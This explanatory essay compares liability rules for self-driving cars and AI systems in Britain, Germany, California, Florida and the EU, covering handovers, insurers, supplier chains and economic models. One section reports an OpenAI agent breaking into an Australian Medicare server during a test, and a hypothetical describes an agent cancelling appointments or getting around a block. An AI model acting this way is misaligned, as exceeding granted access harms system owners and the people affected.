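Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it, and with nobody monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A system that steers well but needs the driver to watch the road fails this test and counts as driver assistance. The driver remains responsible because the car's safety still depends on her attention.

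It would be unfair to tell someone she needn't watch the road and then punish her for not watching it. But the rule leaves drivers of assisted cars with the same monotonous job as the safety driver in Uber's test car.

Drivers also need to know which kind of car they have. From 7 January 2027, companies can't use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market vehicles that lack official approval, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that misleading marketing can make drivers think they don't need to pay attention. Tesla's term "Autopilot" isn't one of the restricted terms, but a second offence covers any marketing likely to mislead people in this way.

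### Before, during and after a handover

Suppose a woman reads a book while her authorised car drives along a motorway. The Act calls her the "user-in-charge", because she is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. If the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, which gives her a set period to take over. Her criminal responsibility changes at each stage:

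| Stage | Her responsibility for driving offences |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | None for the way it drives |
| The transition period is running | Still none, and the car must keep driving safely and legally |
| The period has ended and she hasn't taken over | She loses her immunity, unless the car fails to deal safely with her lack of response |
| She has taken over | She is responsible for her own driving, but not for a danger the car created, unless she also drives carelessly |

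Under the users-in-charge chapter of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a defendant must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period hadn't ended. If she argues instead that the car failed to respond safely after the period ended, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The immunity covers only how the car drives. She can still commit an offence by being drunk, leaving the car parked illegally or failing to pay a toll. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

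The length of the transition period matters because someone who has been reading for an hour may put her hands on the wheel quickly and still need longer to understand the traffic. The Act requires enough time to prepare and take control, but it leaves the number of seconds to later rules.

### The companies responsible for the driving

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This company, probably the manufacturer or software developer, must be of good repute and financial standing, and has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. If an update makes a five-year-old car worse at recognising cyclists, the entity has to deal with the problem, even if the car was safe when it was sold.

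Some vehicles, such as driverless taxis, make journeys without a user-in-charge. The Act provides for a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems on these journeys. If a taxi stops on a level crossing, for example, the operator has to notice and get it moved.

If an authorised car runs a red light, the government can order the self-driving entity to prevent similar violations, compensate affected road users or pay a penalty. It can't use these sanctions against the entity if the operator's failure alone caused the violation. It can also suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

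The most serious offences are giving the government false safety information and withholding information it requires. Both carry a prison sentence of up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The person the company nominated as responsible for the information and senior managers who consented can also be guilty of giving false information or withholding it.

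But nobody takes over the user's criminal liability for the driving. If a car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the company has been honest with the regulator, the Act provides for penalties and suspension, whereas a human driver might have gone to prison. Corporate manslaughter law would still cover a gross failure by the company's management. This seems fair when the company took reasonable care, though the pedestrian's family might disagree.

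### The insurer pays first

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation for victims. Its part on *Automated vehicles* makes the insurer liable when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The person in the driver's seat can also claim for their own injuries.

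A court can reduce the compensation if the victim was partly to blame. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because she carelessly let the car drive itself when that wasn't appropriate.

The 2018 Act also deals with missed updates. Suppose the owner ignores an update that she knows is critical for safety, and the car hits a cyclist. The insurer must still pay the cyclist, but it can recover the money from the owner if the policy allows this. The policy can also exclude the owner's claim for her own injuries.

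Once the amount of compensation is settled, the insurer can claim against anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. The insurer may then have to prove a defect, which could be difficult and expensive. But both companies can afford experts, and the victim doesn't have to wait for the result.

Insurers still need to know who or what was driving. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to vehicle data as one of the most significant unresolved issues. Without a reliable record of when a transition demand began and ended, a dispute about who had control could depend on the driver's memory of a few seconds.

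### British implementation in 2027

The government expects to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to a written answer published by UK Parliament (2026). It can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, so no driver can yet rely on the user-in-charge immunity. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* says the draft statement sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than the average driver's. A further consultation on the wider rules is due around the turn of the year.

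A permit scheme for passenger services began in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use it. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber's cars, which use technology from the British company Wayve, have private hire licences and so legally need a human driver. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a minister says the government will bring pilot vehicles under the 2018 insurance rule if they can drive themselves for at least part of a journey without a safety driver monitoring them.

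### Germany's keeper and technical supervisor

German law makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for injuries and property damage that arise from its operation. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle for their own purposes, usually the registered holder. This rule long predates self-driving cars and applies whether a person or a computer is driving. The keeper escapes liability to an injured pedestrian only in cases of force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural disaster.

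A German victim therefore rarely needs to know exactly when a handover took place. A British victim may need to, because the insurer is strictly liable only for accidents the car causes while driving itself. If a person was driving, the victim normally has to prove carelessness.

The keeper must have liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. For automated driving, German law doubles the usual limits on the keeper's strict liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage from one accident.

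In a car that can hand control back to a person, whoever switches on the automated system still counts as the driver. She may turn her attention away from the road but must stay ready to take over without delay when the car signals her to or when it should be obvious that she needs to. If there is a crash, the law presumes that she was at fault unless she shows that she acted carefully. The car must record the time and place of each change of control and each request to take over.

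Since 2021, German law has also allowed vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas. These need a technical supervisor, a person who can work remotely and doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. The supervisor has four main tasks:

- Assess a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes when it can't continue normally, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, and approve it if it is safe.
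- Switch off the autonomous driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
- Evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any necessary safety measures.
- Contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped in a safe state, and arrange any help needed for road safety.

The supervisor's job is better designed than watching a road for hours in case something goes wrong, because she acts at defined moments and the vehicle has to supply the information she needs. But she may never learn of a danger the vehicle fails to detect.

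The keeper must ensure that somebody does this work, and its insurance must also cover the supervisor. A supervisor who carelessly approves a dangerous manoeuvre can be liable under ordinary negligence law, but the victim doesn't have to prove that mistake to get compensation from the keeper.

### Notices to driverless-car companies in California

Ordinary traffic tickets are written for human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no human driver.

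A state law, AB 1777, has partly fixed this since 1 July 2026. Police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company when its car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and restrict or suspend the company's permit. Unlike a speeding ticket, the notice doesn't carry an automatic fine.

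The permit gives the department considerable power. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone. A company with thousands of cars could easily pay a few hundred dollars per violation, but losing access to freeways gives it a strong reason to fix the software.

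### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver assistance system, so he was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

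In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

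Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The claimants reply that he was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The case was still pending in November, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled since.

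The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry (*Benavides v Tesla Inc*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the limit is based on Tesla's share of that award, it would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

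McGee bore most of the blame because the system only assisted him as the driver, but that didn't protect Tesla from a product claim. This seems right in principle, because a reckless driver and a carmaker that made recklessness more likely can both be at fault. It is much harder to say whether a third was the correct share for Tesla, and another jury could easily have chosen a different figure.

### One crash under three sets of rules

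Suppose the woman with the book is on a motorway when her car issues a transition demand and gives her ten seconds to take over. She puts down the book, but four seconds into that period the car misreads a lane closure and hits a maintenance worker, whose losses come to 600,000 in the local currency. The British column is based on the assumption that the 2024 Act is fully in force and the car is authorised.

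| | Britain | Germany | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the worker? | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer | The manufacturer, the woman or both, depending on the verdict or a settlement |
| What must he prove? | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | That the injury arose from the car's operation | A defect or carelessness, and that it caused his injury |
| Is she responsible for the driving? | No, because the transition period was still running | Probably not, if she was responding without delay | Probably not under traffic law, which treats an engaged automated system as the operator, but he can still sue her |
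| Can the manufacturer end up paying? | Yes, if the insurer proves that it is liable | Yes, if the insurer proves that it is liable | Yes, for its share of the fault |

In Florida, a jury might find the manufacturer 70% responsible and the woman 30%. The worker could then collect $420,000 from the manufacturer and, if the woman had enough insurance or savings, $180,000 from her. Many American drivers are insured for much less than that. He might also wait years for the money, as the claimants in *Benavides* have.

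If she grabbed the wheel one second before the impact, she would probably keep her immunity in Britain, because the car created the danger and she had little chance to avoid it. The insurer would still have to pay, because the 2018 Act covers even accidents that a self-driving car only partly causes.

If the car had only driver assistance, she would clearly be at fault for reading. The British worker would have to prove that the driver was careless, which would be easy here, and her ordinary motor insurance would pay. The German keeper would still be strictly liable. In Florida, the case would be much like *Benavides*.

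### What hiring and medicine could borrow

The handover rules would transfer well to some medical systems, without requiring vehicle-style registration or a new kind of insurance. The law could require a hospital's automated insulin pump to warn a nurse clearly, give her enough time to reach the patient, and keep the dose within safe limits until she responds.

Legislators could also base an overseer's immunity on what the system is authorised to do alone. If a regulator authorised an AI system to clear certain mammograms as normal without a radiologist, the radiologist shouldn't be liable for a cancer the system missed on a scan she was never meant to see. If she has to read every scan, the system is closer to driver assistance, and she should remain responsible for reading each one with reasonable care. This would stop a hospital from claiming the savings of automation while leaving a doctor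 liable for every result.

A legal role like the self-driving entity would also be useful in hiring. The EU AI Act already gives the provider continuing duties, but requiring the provider to be in good financial standing would make it less likely that 40 retailers were left with an unsupported tool. Penalties for withholding safety information could also apply to almost any AI company.

The insurer-first rule is harder to copy. A car's registration number leads to an insurer, and a crash usually has an obvious time and place. A rejected applicant has no such event to report, and even if every retailer had insurance, she would still have to prove that the tool caused her a loss.

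Motor insurers also have millions of policies and long records of what injuries cost. Hospitals often have malpractice cover, so an insurer-first rule could work for a surgical robot or an insulin pump that injures a patient. The rule would be difficult to apply to a diagnostic tool, because a patient whose cancer was missed might have become just as ill with an earlier diagnosis.

Authorisation also depends on an agreed standard. People broadly agree that a car shouldn't run red lights or hit pedestrians, and regulators can compare its driving with a careful driver's. But employers disagree about what makes a good shop assistant, and a tool can match an experienced recruiter's choices by reproducing her prejudices. A hiring regulator could still set limits on transcription errors and differences between groups, but a licence based on those tests wouldn't show that the tool chose the right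 people.

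## Dividing losses among suppliers, users and insurers

When a British motor insurer compensates a cyclist hit by a self-driving car, it can try to recover the money from the carmaker. Other AI systems often involve a longer chain of companies. A hospital may buy an application whose developer relies on another company's model. If the application harms a patient, she needs one payment from somebody who can afford it, and the companies then have to settle who bears the loss, partly under contracts she has never seen.

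### Who covers a bankrupt supplier's share

Suppose a hospital uses an application that recommends doses of a blood thinner. The model misreads kidney results, the application has no upper limit on doses, and the hospital gives its pharmacist too little time to check. A patient suffers a serious bleed, and her damages come to €900,000. A court attributes 50% of the responsibility to the model supplier, 30% to the application maker and 20% to the hospital.

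Under joint and several liability, each liable party owes the victim the full amount. The victim can collect it from any of them, but only once. The European Union's product liability directive applies this rule to "economic operators", such as manufacturers, component makers and importers. A hospital that only uses an AI application isn't an economic operator, so its liability depends on national law. Many European countries have a similar rule for parties whose separate mistakes cause the same damage.

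If the hospital pays the €900,000, it can seek recourse of €450,000 from the model supplier and €270,000 from the application maker. The directive leaves the division to national law, so the same accident could produce different shares in Lisbon and Vienna. If the model supplier is bankrupt, the result depends on the rule for missing shares:

| Situation | Model supplier pays | Application maker pays | Hospital pays | Patient goes without |
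|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | €450,000 | €270,000 | €180,000 | €0 |
| Supplier bankrupt, the others divide its share 3:2 | €0 | €540,000 | €360,000 | €0 |
| Supplier bankrupt, the hospital paid first and absorbs its share | €0 | €270,000 | €630,000 | €0 |
| Supplier bankrupt, each party owes only its own share | €0 | €270,000 | €180,000 | €450,000 |

German law generally follows the second row. The last row resembles the Florida rule, under which a manufacturer pays only for its own share of the fault.

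Under joint and several liability, if one company goes bankrupt, the others must cover its share of the patient's damages. That seems fair to the application maker, which chose the model supplier and could have checked its finances. It is harsher on the hospital, which may never have dealt with the supplier and could have to pay 70% of the damages when it was only 20% responsible.

The pharmacist's mistake doesn't reduce what the application maker owes the patient, so the maker has to pay her in full and pursue the hospital afterwards. Article 5 of the directive also lets anyone who has legally taken over the patient's rights bring her claim, so a health insurer that paid for her treatment might sue the application maker for those costs.

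### Liability caps and indemnities

A liability cap limits what one company can claim from another, and an indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses. Both can considerably change the final division of losses without affecting the patient's rights under the directive.

Suppose the model supplier is solvent but has capped its liability to the application maker at €100,000. If the patient collects from the application maker, the application maker recovers €100,000 from the supplier and €180,000 from the hospital, and bears the remaining €620,000. If she collects from the hospital instead, the hospital can probably claim the full €450,000 from the supplier, because the two have no contract. The supplier can protect itself by making the application maker indemnify it against such claims, but the indemnity is worth very little if the application maker has no money or insurance.

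The directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree to waive recourse against that company. The company must have been small, counting any partner or linked companies, when it put the component on the market. A start-up therefore keeps the waiver for that component after it grows, but a small subsidiary of a large group may not qualify.

With a waiver, the application maker would bear the supplier's €450,000 as well as its own €270,000. But the patient could still sue the supplier directly. The directive has no express rule on whether the supplier could then recover everything from the application maker, so the contract should include one.

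### Contracts that make the customer check

AI suppliers commonly require customers to have a person review outputs before relying on them. A hospital's contract might require a pharmacist to independently verify every dose the AI system recommends. If the system makes 400 recommendations a day and each check takes two minutes, the hospital has agreed to more than 13 hours of checking a day. If it pays for only four hours, it breaches the contract every day, usually without consequences.

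After an injury, the supplier can use that breach to resist the hospital's claim, and perhaps to demand an indemnity. The clause therefore makes the hospital responsible for oversight and for the losses when oversight fails. This is fair if the hospital knew how much checking the application needed and got a lower price in return. It is much less fair if the supplier advertised the application as a way to save pharmacists' time.

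The supplier can't use the contract to escape its duties under the AI Act, including the duty to design a high-risk system that people can oversee. A hospital with enough bargaining power could ask the supplier to show that pharmacists catch errors at the pace the contract assumes, and make the review duty depend on that evidence. Smaller customers will often have to accept the standard terms.

### An update that degrades another company's system

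The dosing example assumes that somebody made a mistake. Schnurr describes a hospital where that may not be true. It uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, each of which passed its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
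- System C monitors patients on the ward and gives earlier alerts for those with a high rating from A.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly based on C's results.

A's vendor recalibrates its model on more recent patients, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and C can perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

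Suppose, for example, that the old version of A put a 78-year-old woman's risk at 12%, and the new version puts it, more accurately, at 7%. C treats anyone above 10% as high-risk and alerts a nurse when such a patient's heart rate passes 110. The limit for everyone else is 130. After surgery, her heart rate rises to 120 and stays there for three hours. C would have alerted a nurse under the old score, but it doesn't under the new one. The old version's overestimates had led C to monitor elderly patients more closely, and C's vendor had unknowingly relied on them.

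It is hard to say who breached a duty. A's vendor improved its product and followed its plan. C's vendor tested its system properly on the scores available at the time, and the hospital followed the instructions for each system. A claimant could argue that the hospital should have tested the whole chain after the update, or that A's vendor should have monitored how its scores affected other systems, as Article 72 of the AI Act requires where relevant. Both arguments are weaker if the hospital didn't know about the update and A's vendor didn't know about the connection.

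Strict liability might still help the patient. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products, and C's vendor designed its system to use A's scores. The vendor could have made C check which version of A produced the scores and warn staff about any version the vendor hadn't tested. If a court finds C defective for this reason, its vendor may have to bear the whole loss, because the directive allows recourse only against others who are liable, and a more accurate risk score is hard to describe as a defect.

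### What Article 25(4) makes suppliers share

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any company that supplies AI systems, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

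If C's vendor built A's scores into its product, the two vendors probably need such an agreement. A useful one would require A's vendor to give 30 days' notice of a recalibration and supply old and new scores for the same patients. C's vendor could then see that many elderly patients would fall below 10% and adjust its threshold before the update.

Article 25(4) fits less well if the hospital connected the systems itself. A's vendor then supplies the hospital, which is a deployer, and may have no relationship with C's vendor. The hospital would have to put the same notice requirements into each of its contracts and arrange the tests. Because the article concerns information and assistance rather than payment, even a good agreement may leave open who pays when the information arrives late.

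### Actions that no user requested

An AI agent can cause a loss by taking steps nobody asked for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent's task, part of an internal test, was to find information about public spending on medicine.

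Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first failed to get non-public data from another agency. Without an account or password, it made the Medicare server carry out instructions, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

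The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public security tips. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

OpenAI built the model, set the task and ran the agent, so it had no customer to share responsibility with. It was harder to determine whether the company had done anything unlawful. A lawyer explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an agent has no legal personality, so a prosecutor would have to attribute intent or knowledge to the company. OpenAI called the access accidental.

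Legal responsibility remains largely unsettled. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company "should have handled our responsibilities better" (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). The federal police said they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. No court appears to have ruled on the breach, and neither side has announced compensation.

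In a civil claim over the breach, the Australian government could argue that OpenAI was careless to give an agent internet access without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI could reply that the portal was insecure. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

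The Australian government has concentrated on changing the law. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). This would largely avoid the problem of intent, because a court would look at the company's precautions. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that companies will have to report such incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged reporting was still voluntary. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

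Responsibility is harder to divide when a customer runs the agent. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent cancels 200 appointments because the patients hadn't confirmed them. Both the hospital and the application maker seem partly responsible, because the hospital gave the agent permission to cancel appointments and the application maker could have required a person to approve bulk cancellations. If the hospital had blocked cancellations and the agent found a way around the block, most of the responsibility should move to the companies that built the agent. A court would need a log of the instructions, permissions and actions to tell these cases apart.

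### A model of penalties for missing human backup

A customer may also want proof that a supplier has people who can take over when its AI fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) assumes that customers can't observe this directly. A supplier can then show that it has such people only by promising to pay a large sum if it fails, because that promise would be too expensive for a supplier without them.

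The supplier's promised payment must be at least *v*/*θ*, where *v* is the value at stake and *θ* is the chance that the customer can prove the failure. It can't exceed either what the supplier can pay or *m* × *v*, where *m* is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce.

Suppose a job is worth €300,000 and the customer has an 80% chance of proving a failure. The supplier must promise to pay at least €375,000 if a failure is proved. If the customer checks the work with a tool based on the same underlying model as the supplier's system, both may make the same mistakes, and the chance of proof might fall to 60%. The supplier must then promise at least €500,000, or about 1.67 times the loss. This promise can't work if courts enforce only €300,000 of it.

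English courts can enforce a promise to pay more than the loss unless the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. In the model, courts recognise human backup as such an interest only if large promises already help customers identify good suppliers, and the promises do this only if people expect courts to enforce them. The market can therefore settle into a state where courts enforce only compensation or one where they enforce up to about four times the loss. With Bauer's figures for England, the market reaches the higher state if people expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, and the lower state if they expect less.

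If insurers withdraw long enough that suppliers can't credibly pay 1.77 times the loss, the market falls into the lower state. In Bauer's simulation, the market is still in that state 30 periods after insurance returns. A proof assistant has checked the central logical argument, so the main doubt is whether the assumptions hold.

Several of the model's assumptions look unrealistic. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. Bauer also calibrated the figures instead of estimating them from market data. The model assumes that judges know how widely suppliers share AI models and how solvent the market is, but real judges mostly see evidence about the two parties in front of them. It also assumes that suppliers promise the largest multiple the law might allow, but many cap their liability below the likely loss.

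Customers can also learn something about a supplier's backup without a penalty clause. A hospital could switch off the dosing application for an hour, with extra staff present, and see whether the supplier's experts can take over. Even a few unannounced drills would weaken the assumption that nobody can observe the supplier's ability to do so.

Bauer also identifies a fairly easy way around the problem. The English rule restricts penalties for breaking a contract, but not the contract's main obligations, so the parties can make backup part of the service. For example, the hospital might pay a monthly fee for backup only if the supplier passes that month's drill. The model explains well why a bare promise of human backup is worth little, but its prediction of a lasting collapse is too speculative to guide policy.

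### Exclusions, dedicated policies and proof of oversight

The exclusions that Bauer discusses began in January 2026, when Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. Insurers can choose whether to use the clauses, so two hospitals with similar-looking policies may have very different protection. A malpractice policy might still cover a patient's injury unless it has its own exclusion.

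Insurers worry about AI partly because many customers can suffer the same loss at once. If one faulty update injures a patient in each of 40 hospitals, and each claim costs €900,000, the total is €36 million. Ordinary malpractice claims are much less likely to be made at the same time.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard and independent testing.

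Performance cover might not pay for the loss in Schnurr's hospital. A policy on System A wouldn't pay, because its accuracy improved. A policy on System C might, but only if it was based on C's results in the hospital after the update, not just in the original tests.

Insurers don't appear to share a standard for what counts as proof of human oversight. Written procedures and training certificates are easy to supply but show little about how many errors people catch. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Insurers would get better evidence from tests with planted errors, staffing records, and logs of how often reviewers changed correct outputs.

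Such evidence could be very valuable to an insurer. If the dosing application makes ten harmful errors a year, at an average cost of €90,000 each, and pharmacists catch 30% of them, the expected annual loss is €630,000. If they catch 70%, it falls to €270,000. The hospital could use that difference to negotiate a lower premium or pay for more pharmacists.

The hospital also has a reason not to exaggerate its oversight. If it tells the insurer that a pharmacist checks every dose, and the logs later show that most approvals took a few seconds, the insurer may be able to reduce or refuse payment. The hospital would still owe the patient compensation.

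## What each policy option would change

Economists usually compare liability rules by how much care each one leads people to take. In the standard model, which Shavell (2005) sets out in *Liability for Accidents*, a party chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of harm when the party spends *x*, and *L* is the amount the party would have to pay for that harm. If *L* equals the whole harm, the party's cheapest choice is also the cheapest for society.

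Suppose for now that the company that makes the blood-thinner application has one customer, a hospital. A serious bleed would cause €1,000,000 of harm. Testing costs €6,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a bleed from 2% to 1%.

| | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| The company can pay €1,000,000 | €20,000 | €6,000 + €10,000 = €16,000 |
| The company can pay only €500,000 | €10,000 | €6,000 + €5,000 = €11,000 |

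The richer company tests, but the poorer one saves €1,000 by not testing, although the patient would be just as badly hurt. Testing saves a company money only if it has more than €600,000 to lose. Shavell (2005) finds that parties with too few assets also engage in harmful activities too often, because they don't expect to pay for all the harm.

Now suppose the hospital can spend €3,000 to have a pharmacist review the doses, which halves the remaining risk. Once the company has tested, the review prevents €5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the law makes the company liable for all the harm, the hospital pays for the review and the company keeps the €5,000 saving. A hospital that considered only its own budget would skip the review.

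With a single customer, reviewing without testing is cheapest, at €13,000 in total compared with €14,000 for doing both. But a company can usually test once for all its customers. If it has ten hospitals as customers, the test costs €600 per hospital, and doing both becomes cheapest. The table below shows what each rule would lead the company and the hospitals to do, assuming that everyone can pay, courts judge care correctly and no contract changes the result.

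| Who pays for the harm? | Does the company test? | Do the hospitals review? | Care plus expected harm, per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody except the patient | No | No | €20,000 |
| Always the company | Yes | No | €10,600 |
| Always the hospital | No | Yes | €13,000 |
| Half each, however careful they were | Yes | No | €10,600 |
| Only a party that was careless | Yes | Yes | €8,600 |
| A careless hospital, or otherwise the company | Yes | Yes | €8,600 |

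### Negligence

Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the care courts require pays no damages. This makes the rule effective even against companies with little money. In the one-hospital example, the company with €500,000 would face an expected cost of €10,000 if it didn't test, and could avoid that by spending €6,000 on testing. It would therefore test, and so would any company with more than €300,000 to lose.

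The patient does less well, because if the company tests and the hospital reviews, neither is careless, and she bears her own loss in the 0.5% of years when a bleed still happens. Since nobody else pays for that harm, hospitals may also use the application too much. With ten customers, care costs €3,600 per hospital, so a hospital that gains €6,000 a year from the application would keep it, even though the total cost is €8,600 once her expected loss is included.

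In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) discuss the work of law professor Eric Talley, who argues that negligence rules can provide the right incentives for self-driving cars if courts update their standards of fault. They object that courts can't tell how much safety research a company should have done. A judge can see whether a pharmacist opened a patient's file, but would struggle to say whether another year of work on an AI model would have been worth the money.

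Shavell shows that people may also take too many precautions if courts sometimes misjudge how careful they were.

### Strict liability for one party

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. It defined two kinds of operator. A frontend operator benefits from running the system and has some control over the risk of doing so, as the hospital does. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support, as the application company might.

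An operator of a high-risk system could not have avoided liability by showing that it had been careful or that the AI had acted autonomously. Its only defence would have been force majeure. For systems outside the high-risk list, courts would have presumed the operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise. The European Commission instead proposed a milder directive on evidence, which it later withdrew.

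Bertolini, in the 2025 study for the Parliament, agrees with strict liability but criticises two parts of this plan. The first is the limit on compensation, which was €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The same limit can't suit both a smart-home device and a driverless car that hits several people, and under this plan all the victims of one accident would have shared it.

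Bertolini also criticizes the plan for allowing several operators. Suppose a man with an AI-controlled prosthetic arm crashes his car. He may have steered badly, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced the arm poorly. If each operator is liable only for the risk it controlled, his family must still work out which risk caused the crash, even if the operators are jointly liable.

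Bertolini would instead make a single operator liable to the victim, who wouldn't have to prove a defect. The operator would generally be the last business in contact with the victim that controlled the system and benefited from it. It could insure itself, raise its prices and seek recourse from its suppliers. Bertolini would also accept a special fault-based rule for high-risk systems as a compromise.

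This would be much better for the patient, but it could weaken the manufacturer's incentive to test if the hospital always pays. Bertolini's answer is recourse, which lets a business that has paid many similar claims combine them into one lawsuit against the manufacturer. That works if the contract doesn't cap the manufacturer's liability and the business can prove a defect. Bertolini thinks defects are very hard for victims to prove, and they may be hard for a hospital to prove too.

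Guerra and colleagues give a good reason to make the manufacturer pay first. Manufacturers can pass liability costs on to users through prices, but users can't pass theirs back as easily. A very large hospital group might manage it by refusing to buy untested software, but a small hospital probably couldn't.

### Sharing liability according to care

The European Parliament wanted operators to divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk. But sharing the cost can weaken everyone's incentive to reduce that risk. If the hospital pays half of every loss whatever it does, it won't review doses, because reviewing them costs €3,000 and saves it only €2,500.

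Guerra and colleagues propose a rule called "manufacturer residual liability" that avoids this problem. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if its product had no defect. The hospital then reviews to avoid liability, and the company tests because it pays for any remaining harm.

Hospitals may still use the application too much, because a careful hospital pays for none of the remaining harm. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers charge for each use. If the remaining expected harm is €5,000 a year and the hospital requests 10,000 recommendations, the company could add 50 cents to the price of each recommendation.

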